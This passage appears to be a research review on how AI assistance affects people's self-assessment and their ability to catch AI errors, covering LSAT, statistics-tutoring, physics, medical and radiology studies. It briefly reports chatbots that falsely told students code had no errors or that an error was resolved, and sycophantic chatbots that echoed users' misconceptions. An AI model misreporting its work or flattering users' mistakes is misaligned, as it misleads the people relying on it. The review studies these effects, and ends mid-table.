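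Study 2 had its own unaided group. Fernandes and colleagues also promised participants a 50-pence bonus for an accurate estimate, in case people in Study 1 had not bothered to keep track.

| Group | Number right | Estimated number right | Overestimation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with AI (246 people) | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.5 | .62 |
| Study 2, with AI (245 people) | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.8 | .62 |
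| Study 2, without AI (207 people) | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.9 | .61 |

In Study 2, people who used AI scored 3.6 points higher than those who didn't, and their estimates of their own scores were 3.5 points higher, so the two groups overestimated themselves by almost the same amount. Given how much individuals varied, the true effect of AI could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9 points less overestimation to 0.7 points more. Fernandes and colleagues say in the preprint that overestimation was slightly larger without AI. Aalto University's announcement mentions the unaided group but not how much its members overestimated themselves.

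The preprint is inconsistent about the average unaided score. Its averages for people who had and had not taken the LSAT before are 9.50 and 9.52, which imply about 9.5 for the whole group and an overestimation of 4.1 points, but its significance tests fit an average of 9.71. Neither figure suggests that AI made the overestimation worse.

A more serious weakness is that Fernandes and colleagues excluded 43 of the 250 people in the unaided group but only 5 of the 250 in the AI group, mostly for finishing too quickly. People who rush probably score badly, and they may also overestimate themselves more. If so, the exclusions made the unaided group look better than it was, and made AI look worse by comparison.

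### Hidden mistakes and confidence in single answers

The same results look worse for AI when overestimation is measured as a share of mistakes. People with the assistant got 6.7 problems wrong and thought they had got 2.9 wrong, so they allowed for 43 percent of their mistakes. Unaided people got 10.3 wrong and thought they had got 6.4 wrong, which is 62 percent. Both groups failed to allow for about four mistakes, but that was a larger share for AI users because they made fewer. The number should matter to someone filling in a tax return, while the share should matter more to a manager deciding how much to discount an employee's estimate that two answers are wrong.

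The confidence ratings, however, suggest that AI users overestimated themselves less than unaided people did. AI users' ratings averaged about 85 and 67 percent of their answers were right, while unaided people's ratings averaged about 75 and 49 percent of their answers were right. Read as percentages, the ratings were 18 points too high with AI and 27 points too high without it. The slider ran from "unsure" to "certain", so a rating of 85 may not mean an 85 percent chance of being right, but the difference between the groups doesn't support the idea that AI made calibration worse on this task.

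AI users and the unaided group had equally poor metacognitive sensitivity, meaning that their confidence barely distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. Their AUCs were not far above chance. In Study 2, AI users' average confidence was 86 for right answers and 83 for wrong ones. Because their AUC was no lower than the unaided group's, the result is evidence against the idea that people stop monitoring work when they hand it to an assistant.

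That is surprising, given how people said they worked. In Study 1, 59 percent described relying heavily on the assistant, typically pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Aalto University says most users rarely sent more than one prompt per question. Yet the chat logs contain 11,944 messages for 4,920 problems, an average of 2.4 per problem, so at least some people sent more than one. About three-quarters of the messages were copies of the question.

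### The claim that the Dunning-Kruger pattern vanishes

Fernandes and colleagues also conclude that the Dunning-Kruger pattern disappears when people use AI. This rests on a statistical model in which each person has a skill θ, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts skill into the chance of getting a question right:

expected score = 20 × Φ(θ)

expected estimate = 20 × Φ((θ + *b*) / σ)

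The bias *b* raises everyone's estimate of their own skill by the same amount. Dividing by the noise term σ brings the self-estimates of skilled and unskilled people closer together when σ is above 1. Fernandes and colleagues count a group as showing the Dunning-Kruger pattern if *b* is above 0 and σ is above 1. When σ is 1, self-estimates follow skill, apart from the general optimism that *b* adds.

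In Study 1, the estimated values with AI were 0.45 for *b* and 1.01 for σ. For Jansen and colleagues' unaided sample, *b* was 0.23 and σ was 1.78. Putting these values into the formula gives the following estimates.

| Number right | Estimate with AI | Estimate without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.2 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 13.4 | 11.0 |
| 15 | 17.3 | 13.9 |

Without AI, a person who gets 5 answers right overestimates their score by 3, while a person who gets 15 right underestimates theirs by 1. With AI, everyone overestimates their score by between 2 and 3.5.

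Study 2 replicated only part of this. The noise term was again lower with AI (1.13) than without it (1.53), but the ranges of plausible values overlapped. Bias was 0.63 with AI and 0.75 without it, so the doubling seen in Study 1 did not recur. Fernandes and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the smaller unaided sample in Study 2. A difference between their participants and those of Jansen and colleagues would explain it just as well.

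The raw results still look like the Dunning-Kruger pattern. In Study 1, the 110 lowest scorers overestimated themselves by 4.5 points, while people who scored 14, 15 and 16 did so by 3.4, 2.4 and 1.7 points. Fernandes and colleagues argue that bias alone could produce this pattern. Someone who scores 16 out of 20 can overestimate herself by at most 4 points, so the same optimism produces a smaller error.

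The narrow range of scores makes it hard to tell who is right. More than half of the people in Study 1 scored 14, 15 or 16, and nobody in the top group scored higher than 16. Estimating σ requires comparing people of different skill, and the model treats each score as partly luck, like the number of heads in 20 tosses of a weighted coin. If everyone had the same two-in-three chance on each problem, luck alone would give scores a standard deviation of about 2.1. The standard deviation for AI users in Study 2 was 2.4, which leaves little difference in skill to show how people's estimates change with skill.

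A cruder calculation doesn't require the model. In Study 2, people who got one more answer right estimated their scores about 0.4 points higher on average if they used AI, and 0.3 points higher if they didn't. If people knew their scores, their estimates would be a full point higher. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, and both show the shallow slope that produces the Dunning-Kruger pattern.

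Even a reliable estimate of σ would not settle whether the double curse applies to AI users. The model is a version of the noise-plus-bias account and assigns one σ to a whole group, so it assumes that skilled people judge themselves no better than unskilled people do. An AI user's score is also a poor measure of her skill, since much of it reflects the assistant's work. Fernandes and colleagues did not test what the AI users could do alone, so they could not see whether the weaker reasoners among them overestimated themselves more. They acknowledge in the preprint that AI may have made people equally skilled and equally unaware without removing the underlying effect.

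### Misjudging oneself or misjudging the assistant

A person who copies an assistant's answers and believes it gets 18 out of 20 right will say that she got about 18. If that estimate is too high, it is because she overestimated the assistant, and more insight into her own reasoning would not correct it.

Study 1 has some evidence for this explanation. After the test, participants estimated that the AI would have solved 17.74 problems on its own, about 4 more than it did. They estimated that their joint score with the AI was 1.2 points below that figure, and their actual joint score was 0.7 points below the AI's actual score. So they had a fair idea of how they compared with the AI, but overestimated how well it would do alone.

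The average of 17.74 has a standard deviation of 8.65, which is impossible for answers between 0 and 20 with that average, so some participants must have entered numbers above 20. But the spread was plausible among those who scored 14 and those who scored 16, and they put the AI at 17.7 and 18.0 respectively, so bad entries do not seem to be the reason the average is high.

Participants' expectations before the test also fit this explanation. On average, they predicted that they would solve 15.96 of the 20 problems with the AI, and afterwards they thought they had solved 16.50, so working through the problems barely changed their estimate.

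Other experiments find that people also overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, had 1,237 people do simple mental tasks. Participants predicted that AI would make them significantly faster, but they took about as long with it as without it. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), based on three studies with 2,691 people, concludes that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks and underestimate how often they will use it.

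Misjudging the AI cannot fully explain why people overestimated themselves, because the unaided group did so just as much with no AI to misjudge. Perhaps the two groups made different errors that happened to be the same size. Or both may have shared one habit, such as counting any answer that seems reasonable as right, whoever produced it. Kruger and Dunning described that habit in people's judgments of their own answers.

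The distinction matters for newer assistants. Suppose a model solves 19 of the 20 problems and people copy its answers. They would underestimate themselves by 2 if they still guessed 17, or overestimate by 1 if they all guessed 20. The gap would be small in both cases, though nobody would have become better at noticing a wrong answer. It is an open question whether the results with GPT-4o hold for the models of 2026, and repeating the experiment on the same problems might not answer it, because one wrong answer per person is very little data for calculating an AUC. Researchers would need problems hard enough for the new model to fail on a fair number of them.

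### AI literacy

In Aalto University's announcement, Professor Robin Welsch says that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The evidence comes from a 31-item questionnaire on which AI users rated their own technical understanding of AI, ability to appraise it critically and practical use of it.

Technical understanding correlated with overestimation at .21 in Study 1 and .20 in Study 2, which accounts for about 4 percent of the variation between people. Someone one standard deviation above average in claimed technical understanding overestimated their score by less than one question more than the average person did. Critical appraisal had correlations of .10 and .14, and only the second was statistically significant. Practical use had correlations of .05 and .09, neither of them significant. Practical use is the part of the questionnaire closest to how much people use AI, so there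 is little support for Live Science's headline about people who use AI more.

More worryingly, people in Study 2 who claimed more technical understanding were worse at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. The correlation between claimed understanding and AUC was −.21. In Study 1 it was −.10, which could be due to chance.

These results don't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident, because people who rate themselves generously on a questionnaire may also rate themselves generously on a test. Fernandes and colleagues did not give the questionnaire to the group working without AI, so they could not check whether it predicted overestimation there too. A cautious conclusion is that knowing how AI systems work did not protect people from overestimating their scores. Technical understanding had no reliable link with the scores themselves either.

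### Planning a dinner party and making a diagnosis

Unlike the LSAT problems, most everyday requests to an assistant don't have one right answer. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a dinner party. In their second experiment, 300 people planned four events each. For the second and third events, the researchers randomly chose about half the participants to receive a plan written by GPT-4, from which they had secretly removed three important steps. Everyone rated their confidence in their own planning, from 1 to 7, before and after each event.

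On average, receiving the AI's plan had no effect on people's confidence in themselves, but it weakened the link between their ratings before and after the task. If the average did not move, the weaker link means that advice raised the ratings of people who had started out unsure and lowered those of people who had started out sure. Colombatto and colleagues instead take the weaker link, which was only just statistically significant, as evidence that advice boosts self-confidence. By the fourth event, which everyone planned alone, those who had seen the AI's plans were no more confident in themselves than those who had not.

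The advice improved the plans overall. With it, they contained 55.5 percent of the steps in a model answer, compared with 43.5 percent without it, as scored by GPT-4. But people who saw the AI's plan included only 17.9 percent of the steps that the researchers had removed from it, while people working alone included 24.7 percent of those steps. The advice made people slightly more likely to overlook the steps it left out, and their confidence in themselves did not reflect this.

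In the first experiment, 200 people could ask for the AI's plan, and they did so for 81 percent of the events. Self-confidence rose more among those who declined. People who decline help may differ in other ways from people who accept it, so Colombatto and colleagues ran the second experiment.

*Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?* (Cheatle and Banks, 2026) provides evidence that AI help harms calibration. Participants made diagnostic decisions with different amounts of support, and those with none had the closest match between confidence and accuracy. People became overconfident when the support took over only the judgment, but underconfident when it also took over remembering the information. They may have become underconfident because people who have handed over nearly everything no longer feel entitled to be sure of the result. AI help can therefore harm calibration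 without making people overestimate themselves.

These experiments are easier to reconcile if confidence depends more on having an assistant than on its accuracy. GPT-4o raised people's LSAT scores by about as much as it raised their estimates, so overestimation stayed the same. Shaw and Nave's participants were also more confident with an assistant, whether it was right or wrong. On this reading, the Study 2 result was partly luck, because a less accurate assistant would have raised estimates just as much but scores less, increasing overestimation.

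### What people think they could do alone

People can misjudge their score with AI help ("I got 17 right with ChatGPT") without misjudging their own ability ("I am good at logic"), and vice versa. Research on web search has mostly concerned how people judge their own ability. Colombatto and colleagues cite Fisher and colleagues (2015) and two later papers for the finding that looking things up online inflates people's confidence in their own knowledge.

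The way help arrives seems to affect how much people overestimate themselves. *Harder Than You Think*, a paper on outside assistance and overconfidence, reports eight experiments with 2,440 people. Participants judged themselves more accurately when the help came after a delay or when they had to choose it. A chat assistant answers almost at once, but people usually have to ask it, so its contribution should be easier to remember than that of a program that completes their sentences.

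The LSAT experiments give no sign that using ChatGPT inflated people's view of their unaided ability. Before Study 1, participants thought on average that they would solve 11.64 of the problems without AI. Afterwards, they thought they would have solved 11.61, which is about 2 points above what Jansen and colleagues' unaided test-takers scored. People who worked without AI in Study 2 rated their unaided performance even higher, estimating that they had solved 13.62. But the two studies differed in other ways, including the bonus, and the AI users were guessing how they would have done alone, not how they had done.

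However, habits that form over months of using a chatbot may differ from behaviour in a one-hour session. Koch describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students who practised mathematics over a term. Those with a plain GPT-4 assistant did 48 percent better during practice, but later did 17 percent worse than the control group when they had no assistant. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites research in which students who had practised with unrestricted access to a language model did not recognise that their performance had declined in an unaided exam. Such students overestimate themselves in the ordinary sense, because they think they can do more than they have learned to do.

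### Koch's decoupling model

Koch's review tries to fit these results together. He proposes that AI separates four things that used to move together: the quality of what a person produces, how much she understands, how good she thinks she is, and how well her confidence matches the truth (her calibration). He calls this decoupling, and he rejects the popular idea that AI simply makes the Dunning-Kruger pattern steeper. In his account, AI improves people's output much more than their understanding, they raise their opinion of themselves by about as much as their output has improved, and their calibration gets worse or stays the same.

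The second of these closely matches Study 2, in which scores rose by 3.6 points and estimates by 3.5. The gap between the two therefore stayed about the same, although Koch writes that it "widens" with AI. Only the gap between people's estimates and what they could do alone grew, from about 4 points to about 7. Those estimates would be mistaken if people were claiming the whole score as their own ability, but they weren't, because Fernandes and colleagues had asked them how many problems they solved *using the AI*.

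His third condition is hard to test because it holds whether calibration worsens or stays the same, so only an improvement would count against it. The confidence ratings in Study 2 suggest an improvement, at least in that average confidence exceeded accuracy by a smaller margin.

Koch's explanation of where confidence comes from has better support. He cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI expressed, and remained high after the AI was gone. Colombatto and colleagues found no such lasting effect, perhaps because an AI does not state how sure it is when it plans a camping trip. Koch also predicts that people with independent evidence of their competence, such as expertise or outside feedback, will be less affected, but the LSAT experiments did not test this.

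He concedes that the direct evidence comes from a narrow range of tasks and calls for replications in programming, writing, medicine and office work. Those replications would be more informative if they varied the assistant's accuracy. Researchers could give some participants an assistant that is right half the time, give others one that is right nine times in ten, and leave a third group unaided. If participants' estimates of their own performance were about the same with both assistants, they would be responding to having help, regardless of its accuracy. Testing everyone without help beforehand would show whether those who know least are the most easily misled.

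## How often do novices catch wrong AI answers?

How often novices catch wrong AI answers depends on what they know, the kind of mistake, and whether anyone has asked them to look for one. In one experiment, people learning statistics caught about 15 percent of a chatbot's wrong answers when they had to notice the mistakes for themselves. In another, engineering students who had studied the topic caught 92 percent of an AI's wrong answers when they looked at one solution at a time and said whether it was right.

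### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

The lower figure comes from *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025). Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and planted factual errors in its answers. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), 177 college students and adult learners worked through practice problems and asked the chatbot for help when they wanted it. They also had an online textbook and search engines. They could report a problem using a button under every reply, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage reports.

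On average, participants had about a 15 percent chance of successfully reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30 percent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 percent on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors.

Participants may have noticed more than 15 percent of the errors, because some may not have reported every error they saw. But their practice scores suggest that they believed most of the errors they did not report, since the errors made them miss more than half of the problems they would otherwise have solved. The comparison group had an accurate chatbot, so the scores don't show that a chatbot with errors is worse than no chatbot. The study was also a quasi-experiment, in which researchers do not assign people to groups purely at random, but a gap of 30 points or more is hard to explain by that alone.

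Ignorance of statistics may not fully explain the low rate, since Shaw and Nave's participants followed most of the wrong advice they received even on simple puzzles. Some of the statistics learners may also have missed errors because they did not look for them.

Some participants checked a reply only if it clashed with what they already knew. This fails for a beginner who has no opinion on the point, because the reply has nothing to clash with. It can also mislead a beginner whose opinion is wrong. If he thinks that the mean and the median are always equal, he may accept a reply that agrees and doubt one that correctly says they can differ. A textbook could correct him, but he needs subject knowledge to realise that he should open it. Outside checks therefore do not fully remove the double curse if people rely on their own knowledge to decide when to use them.

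Other participants assumed the chatbot knew better than they did. Participants who trusted it less reported its errors more often. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, a follow-up on redesigned chatbots, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) also attribute missed errors to cognitive overload and a preference for short-term gains.

People with little experience of chatbots and people who were not native English speakers were less likely to report errors. The errors lowered practice scores more among women and among people who knew less about the subject. Stevens News mentions no link between subject knowledge and reporting, though one might expect knowledge to help people catch errors. Perhaps learners who know the material solve the problem their own way and ignore a bad reply without reporting it. Tiffany Li, who led the research, suggests that teachers might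 introduce chatbots only after students have learned the basics.

Undetected errors also lowered participants' self-efficacy, their belief in their ability to succeed. A learner who follows a wrong explanation and then gets the problem wrong may well underrate herself and conclude that she is bad at statistics.

### Feedback with errors in half or all of it

*When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) reported much less damage in a preregistered trial of mathematics tutoring. The researchers randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, all of which worked on twelve problems. Three groups got feedback written by a language model. One group's feedback had no errors, another's had errors in half of the instances, and the third's had errors in every instance. The fourth group got no feedback. The researchers measured learning as the improvement in learners' answers to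 the same questions before and after each lesson.

Learners who got accurate feedback improved more than those who got none, and so did learners whose feedback always contained errors. The learners given errors also spent more time on the problems and were more confused. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that they noticed the errors and thought harder as a result. But feedback that contains an error can also contain correct and useful steps, and learners may have benefited from those.

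In this trial, learners thought the feedback was less accurate when it contained more errors. They evidently had some idea of how reliable the source was, though that is different from knowing which of its answers were wrong. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising erroneous feedback as inaccurate, which supports the weak reading of the double curse. But prior knowledge did not reliably change how the errors affected people's learning, their confusion or the time they took.

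The group with errors in half of its feedback showed no significant improvement. That could be chance, but people may also find it easier to recognize that a source is unreliable when it is always wrong than when it is often right. If so, they would find it even harder with an ordinary assistant, which is wrong much less than half the time.

### Students who had to say right or wrong

*Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026) used mistakes that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had made by itself, rather than planted errors. Deutsch and Oca gave the model screenshots of 46 multiple-choice questions from two standard physics tests, 100 times each. Its answers were correct 76 percent of the time in mechanics and 57 percent in electricity and magnetism. They then showed four of the model's solutions to 38 engineering students who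 had taken or were taking a relevant course, and told the students not to use AI.

| GPT-5.1's solution | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity and magnetism, wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics, right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism, right | 26 | 12 |

The students rejected 70 of the 76 wrong solutions they saw (92 percent) and 16 of the 76 right ones (21 percent). One sentence in the paper says they were worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones, but these counts show the opposite.

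These students were hardly novices. They had studied the material and could work out their own answers to compare with the model's. Deutsch and Oca had also asked them to judge each solution, and half of the solutions were wrong, so the students had reason to be suspicious. Suspicion alone cannot explain the whole result, because it would lead students to reject right and wrong solutions equally often, but it may explain why they rejected a fifth of the right ones.

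Most students were highly confident in their judgments, including several who had accepted a wrong solution, so confidence was a poor indicator of whether a judgment was correct. Students who used AI more frequently tended to make fewer correct judgments (correlation −0.36). Those who were more confident that they could spot AI errors also tended to do worse, though that correlation (−0.30) could be due to chance. Each student judged only four solutions and the average score was 3.4, so one mistake could move a student from the top of the group to the lower half.

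GPT-5.1 had given both wrong answers in most of its 100 attempts. A student who asked the model again would probably have received the same wrong answer, so getting the same answer again is weak evidence that it is right.

Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023), in *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, ran an early experiment of this kind with the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, which used the much weaker GPT-3.5. Physics students in Göttingen, most in their first semester, rated four answers to each of three questions. All four were labelled "ChatGPT", but the researchers had written one of them, the only correct and complete answer. On a question about rolling cylinders, which most students had seen in class a few weeks earlier, students gave the researchers' answer 4.0 out of 5 for scientific accuracy and ChatGPT's three answers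 about 2.1 on average.

The hardest question was why scraps of paper in a glass of stirred water gather in the middle of the bottom. Friction with the bottom sets up a current that carries them inwards, but few students knew this. One faulty answer, a vague account of buoyancy and "the natural balancing of the currents", scored nearly as well as the correct one. Dahlkemper and colleagues think this was because it seemed to answer the question and contained nothing plainly false.

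On the two easier questions, students who thought they would have done well on the question in an exam distinguished more sharply between the correct answer and the faulty ones. On the hardest question, their estimate of their own knowledge made no difference, perhaps because hardly any of them knew enough for it to help. These estimates are also uncertain, because people judge their own knowledge badly. The students saw right and wrong answers to the same question, whereas a chatbot user usually gets a single reply and has nothing to compare it to.

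Students tended to give higher accuracy ratings to answers they rated as better written, with correlations between .45 and .60. Later models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but there is no reason to think their remaining mistakes are less well written.

### Mistakes that show and mistakes that don't

Detection rates also depend on the type of mistake. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) describes errors in a language model's feedback on a mock statistics exam, which ranged from single wrong words to wrong explanations of concepts. Sometimes the model did not accept a correct answer, which a student who is sure of her answer may well object to. But in 30 cases it assumed the wrong scale for a variable in a regression, a technique for estimating how one quantity changes with another. A student new to regression has little reason to question this.

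Other mistakes have visible effects that a novice cannot interpret. In *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025), a chatbot repeatedly failed to correct faulty code, then told the student that the code had no errors and the exercise had no solution. Another student had an error message they could not understand, and the chatbot claimed to have resolved the error. Both students had a sign that something was wrong, but they needed to know some programming to tell whether the fault lay with the chatbot, the exercise or themselves.

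In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), computer engineering students reported noticing AI errors mostly in coding and technical topics, which they knew well. This fits the double curse, but it is weak evidence because students can't report errors they missed, and these students probably ask about code more than about most other things.

People can doubt a wrong answer and still accept it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used an assistant with planted errors to rank survival items, summarise an article and plan a trip. People who let more of the errors into their work tended to skip the task description and paste in whole sections of the assistant's text. Some of them hesitated over a wrong answer, but they asked the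 same assistant about it and accepted its original answer. People who let in fewer errors read the task carefully first and edited what they pasted.

### Asking and judging in medical scenarios

Users can also go wrong before they get an answer, by leaving out something the assistant needs to know. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to distinguish these omissions from mistakes in judging the answer. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of medical problems ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. Participants had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which for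 most was a search engine or a trusted website.

| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full description | 94.9% |
| Model, at some point in a conversation with a participant | 66–73%, depending on the model |
| Participant, in the final answer | Under 34.5% |

When participants questioned the models themselves, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 26 percentage points less often than when they received the full description. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter, so asking good questions also takes some medical knowledge. The models also made mistakes. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed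 around the brain, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Participants then lost at least as much by judging the suggestions badly. A relevant condition came up in about 69 percent of conversations but in barely half as many final answers, so participants left out a correct suggestion about half the time or more. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7 percent were correct, which is less than 5 percentage points better than picking from the suggestions at random.

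This differs from catching an error in a single answer, and some participants may have forgotten a suggestion or thought it not worth listing. A few did well, including one who appears to have held back some information and used it later to test the model's suggestions, and another who steered the conversation away from the model's mistakes.

People who used their usual sources instead of a language model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, even though the model alone almost always named one. The two groups chose the right course of action about equally often. Bean and colleagues cite research in which doctors with a language model also did worse than the model alone.

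Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient and told it to act as someone with no medical knowledge. It consulted the same three models and named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, far more often than the human participants did. GPT-4o still had medical knowledge while playing this role, which may have helped it ask questions and choose among the answers.

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and newer models may be better at asking users for missing details. That would reduce the errors that arise when users leave out details, but it would not by itself help someone choose between two plausible conditions.

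### When the user's mistake comes back in the answer

Novices should be more likely to catch an assistant's mistakes than their own, unless the assistant is repeating a mistake they made. Language models tend to agree with what users tell them, which researchers call sycophancy.

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, tested the effect of an agreeable chatbot on 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student tried to improve two badly performing models, one with a chatbot instructed to support the user's beliefs and one with an ordinary chatbot. In earlier tests, the two chatbots had been about equally accurate on questions that contained no misconception. On average, students achieved 49 percent of the possible improvement with the ordinary chatbot and 5 percent with the agreeable one, a result statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.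 They still rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71 percent noticed no difference between them.

Bo and colleagues encouraged students to put their own theories to the chatbots, so the experiment shows how a chatbot's agreement affects students, but not how often chatbots agree. Another program that had seen the solutions also gave both chatbots a list of the student's misconceptions, which left the ordinary chatbot better placed to correct students than most assistants would be.

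Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, found a milder version of the problem without telling the model to agree. Sixty people with little experience of chatbots ranked items for a survival scenario, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final one. Their first rankings contained an average of 2.2 items that experts would not have chosen. For each additional wrong item in a person's first ranking, GPT-4o's advice contained about 0.25 more wrong items. Final rankings were worse when the advice repeated more of the person's errors. Koyuturk and colleagues note that a model may repeat an item simply because it is already in the conversation.

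Some participants in Li and colleagues' study checked whether the chatbot's reply contradicted what they already believed. This check can't catch a mistake that comes from the user, because the reply will match what the user believes.

### What a low catch rate is worth

Suppose a novice gets 1,000 answers from an assistant and 100 of them are wrong. He rejects 15 percent of the wrong answers, as in the statistics experiment, and we assume he also rejects 5 percent of the right ones. He therefore rejects 15 wrong answers and 45 right ones. Of the 940 answers he accepts, 85 are wrong, so his judgment lowers the error rate only from 10 percent to about 9 percent.

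In general, if a share *w* of the answers is wrong, and he rejects a share *c* of the wrong answers and a share *f* of the right ones, then

errors among accepted answers = *w*(1 − *c*) / [*w*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*)].

With an assistant that gets only 10 of the 1,000 answers wrong, he catches 1.5 errors and rejects 49.5 right answers. The table compares him with someone with the same rates as Deutsch and Oca's engineering students.

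| Judge | Wrong answers in 1,000 | Errors caught | Right answers rejected | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice (rejects 15% of wrong, 5% of right) | 100 | 15 | 45 | 9.0% |
| Novice | 10 | 1.5 | 49.5 | 0.9% |
| Engineering student (rejects 92% of wrong, 21% of right) | 100 | 92 | 189 | 1.1% |
| Engineering student | 10 | 9 | 208 | 0.1% |

The engineering student removes nearly all the errors but also rejects about a fifth of the right answers. If she looks up each rejected answer and finds the truth, she loses only time. The novice can do the same, but he would look up 4 answers for every error he found with the first assistant and 34 with the second, and he would still miss 85 percent of the errors.

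Novices who replace rejected answers with their own gain only if their own are right more often. With the first assistant, 45 of the novice's 60 rejected answers were right, so he would have to get more than 75 percent of those questions right. With the second, he would need 97 percent. He almost certainly can't do that, so he would do better to accept every answer.

These figures assume that catch rates stay the same as assistants improve. Those rates may well fall if people check less and the remaining errors are harder to see. Even if the engineering student still caught 92 percent of errors, nearly all the answers she rejected from the better assistant would have been correct. Her own answers to those questions would need to be right about 96 percent of the time to do as well as the ones she rejected.

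## How much does subject knowledge help people catch AI errors?

If the double curse is right, people who know a subject should catch AI errors that novices miss. The engineering students caught far more errors than the statistics learners, but the two groups judged different answers under different conditions. Studies that show the same AI output to people with different amounts of experience are a better test. Most of these studies come from medicine, where years of practice are a rough measure of knowledge, and several test programs that read medical images rather than chatbots.

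Subject knowledge could help people spot an error, know what to check, and recognise when a question is beyond them. A cardiologist reading an assistant's answer about a heart drug may see at once that the dose is too high. She may know that the guideline the answer cites changed last year, and look it up. She may also realise that a question about the patient's kidneys is outside her expertise and call a colleague. These abilities are separate, and the evidence for each differs.

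### Radiologists given wrong ratings

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists at three levels of experience rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

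| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists did about equally well. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but moderate experience helped very little. The very experienced group can't simply have been more reluctant to accept suggestions, because then they would also have rejected more of the right ones and scored lower on those.

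Rating a mammogram means choosing from a short list of categories. This tests recognition, as do picking one of four options in an exam and answering Kruger and Dunning's grammar questions, so the double curse should apply here if it applies anywhere. The very experienced radiologists' advantage supports the weak reading of the double curse, but even they were wrong on more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong AI suggestion.

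Sánchez warns against applying these figures to real clinics. The AI was simulated, its error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. The table also doesn't show how each group would have rated the same images without AI suggestions, so the inexperienced radiologists might have made some of their errors anyway.

### False alarms on brain scans

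In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at scans of the brain's arteries with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery that can burst) where there was none.

Without AI, inexperienced readers correctly called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, moderately experienced readers in 18 and very experienced readers in 19. With the AI's false alarms, the count fell to 7 for inexperienced readers and 14 for moderately experienced readers, but stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

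The inexperienced readers had therefore done as well as the experts when they worked alone. This seems to conflict with the double curse, since they apparently knew enough to answer correctly, but the AI may have made the question harder. One of its false alarms was a harmless widening where a small artery branches off, which it marked as an aneurysm. A reader who overlooks the widening will still correctly call the scan normal, but one who sees the AI's mark needs to know why the widening isn't an aneurysm. If this is what happened, novices need more knowledge to reject a wrong suggestion than to reach the right answer alone.

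The exact figures are uncertain because they are based on thirty readings per level, from only a few people. It would be rash to conclude that very experienced readers are immune to wrong suggestions, since such suggestions badly affected the experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

### When experts reject good advice

Senior doctors know more than junior ones, but they are also used to being right, and may reject advice for that reason alone. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* shows the harm this can do. Clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images, saw an AI's diagnosis, and could then change their own. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments.

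| Clinicians | Initial disagreements with the AI | Rejected the AI's diagnosis | Correct after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
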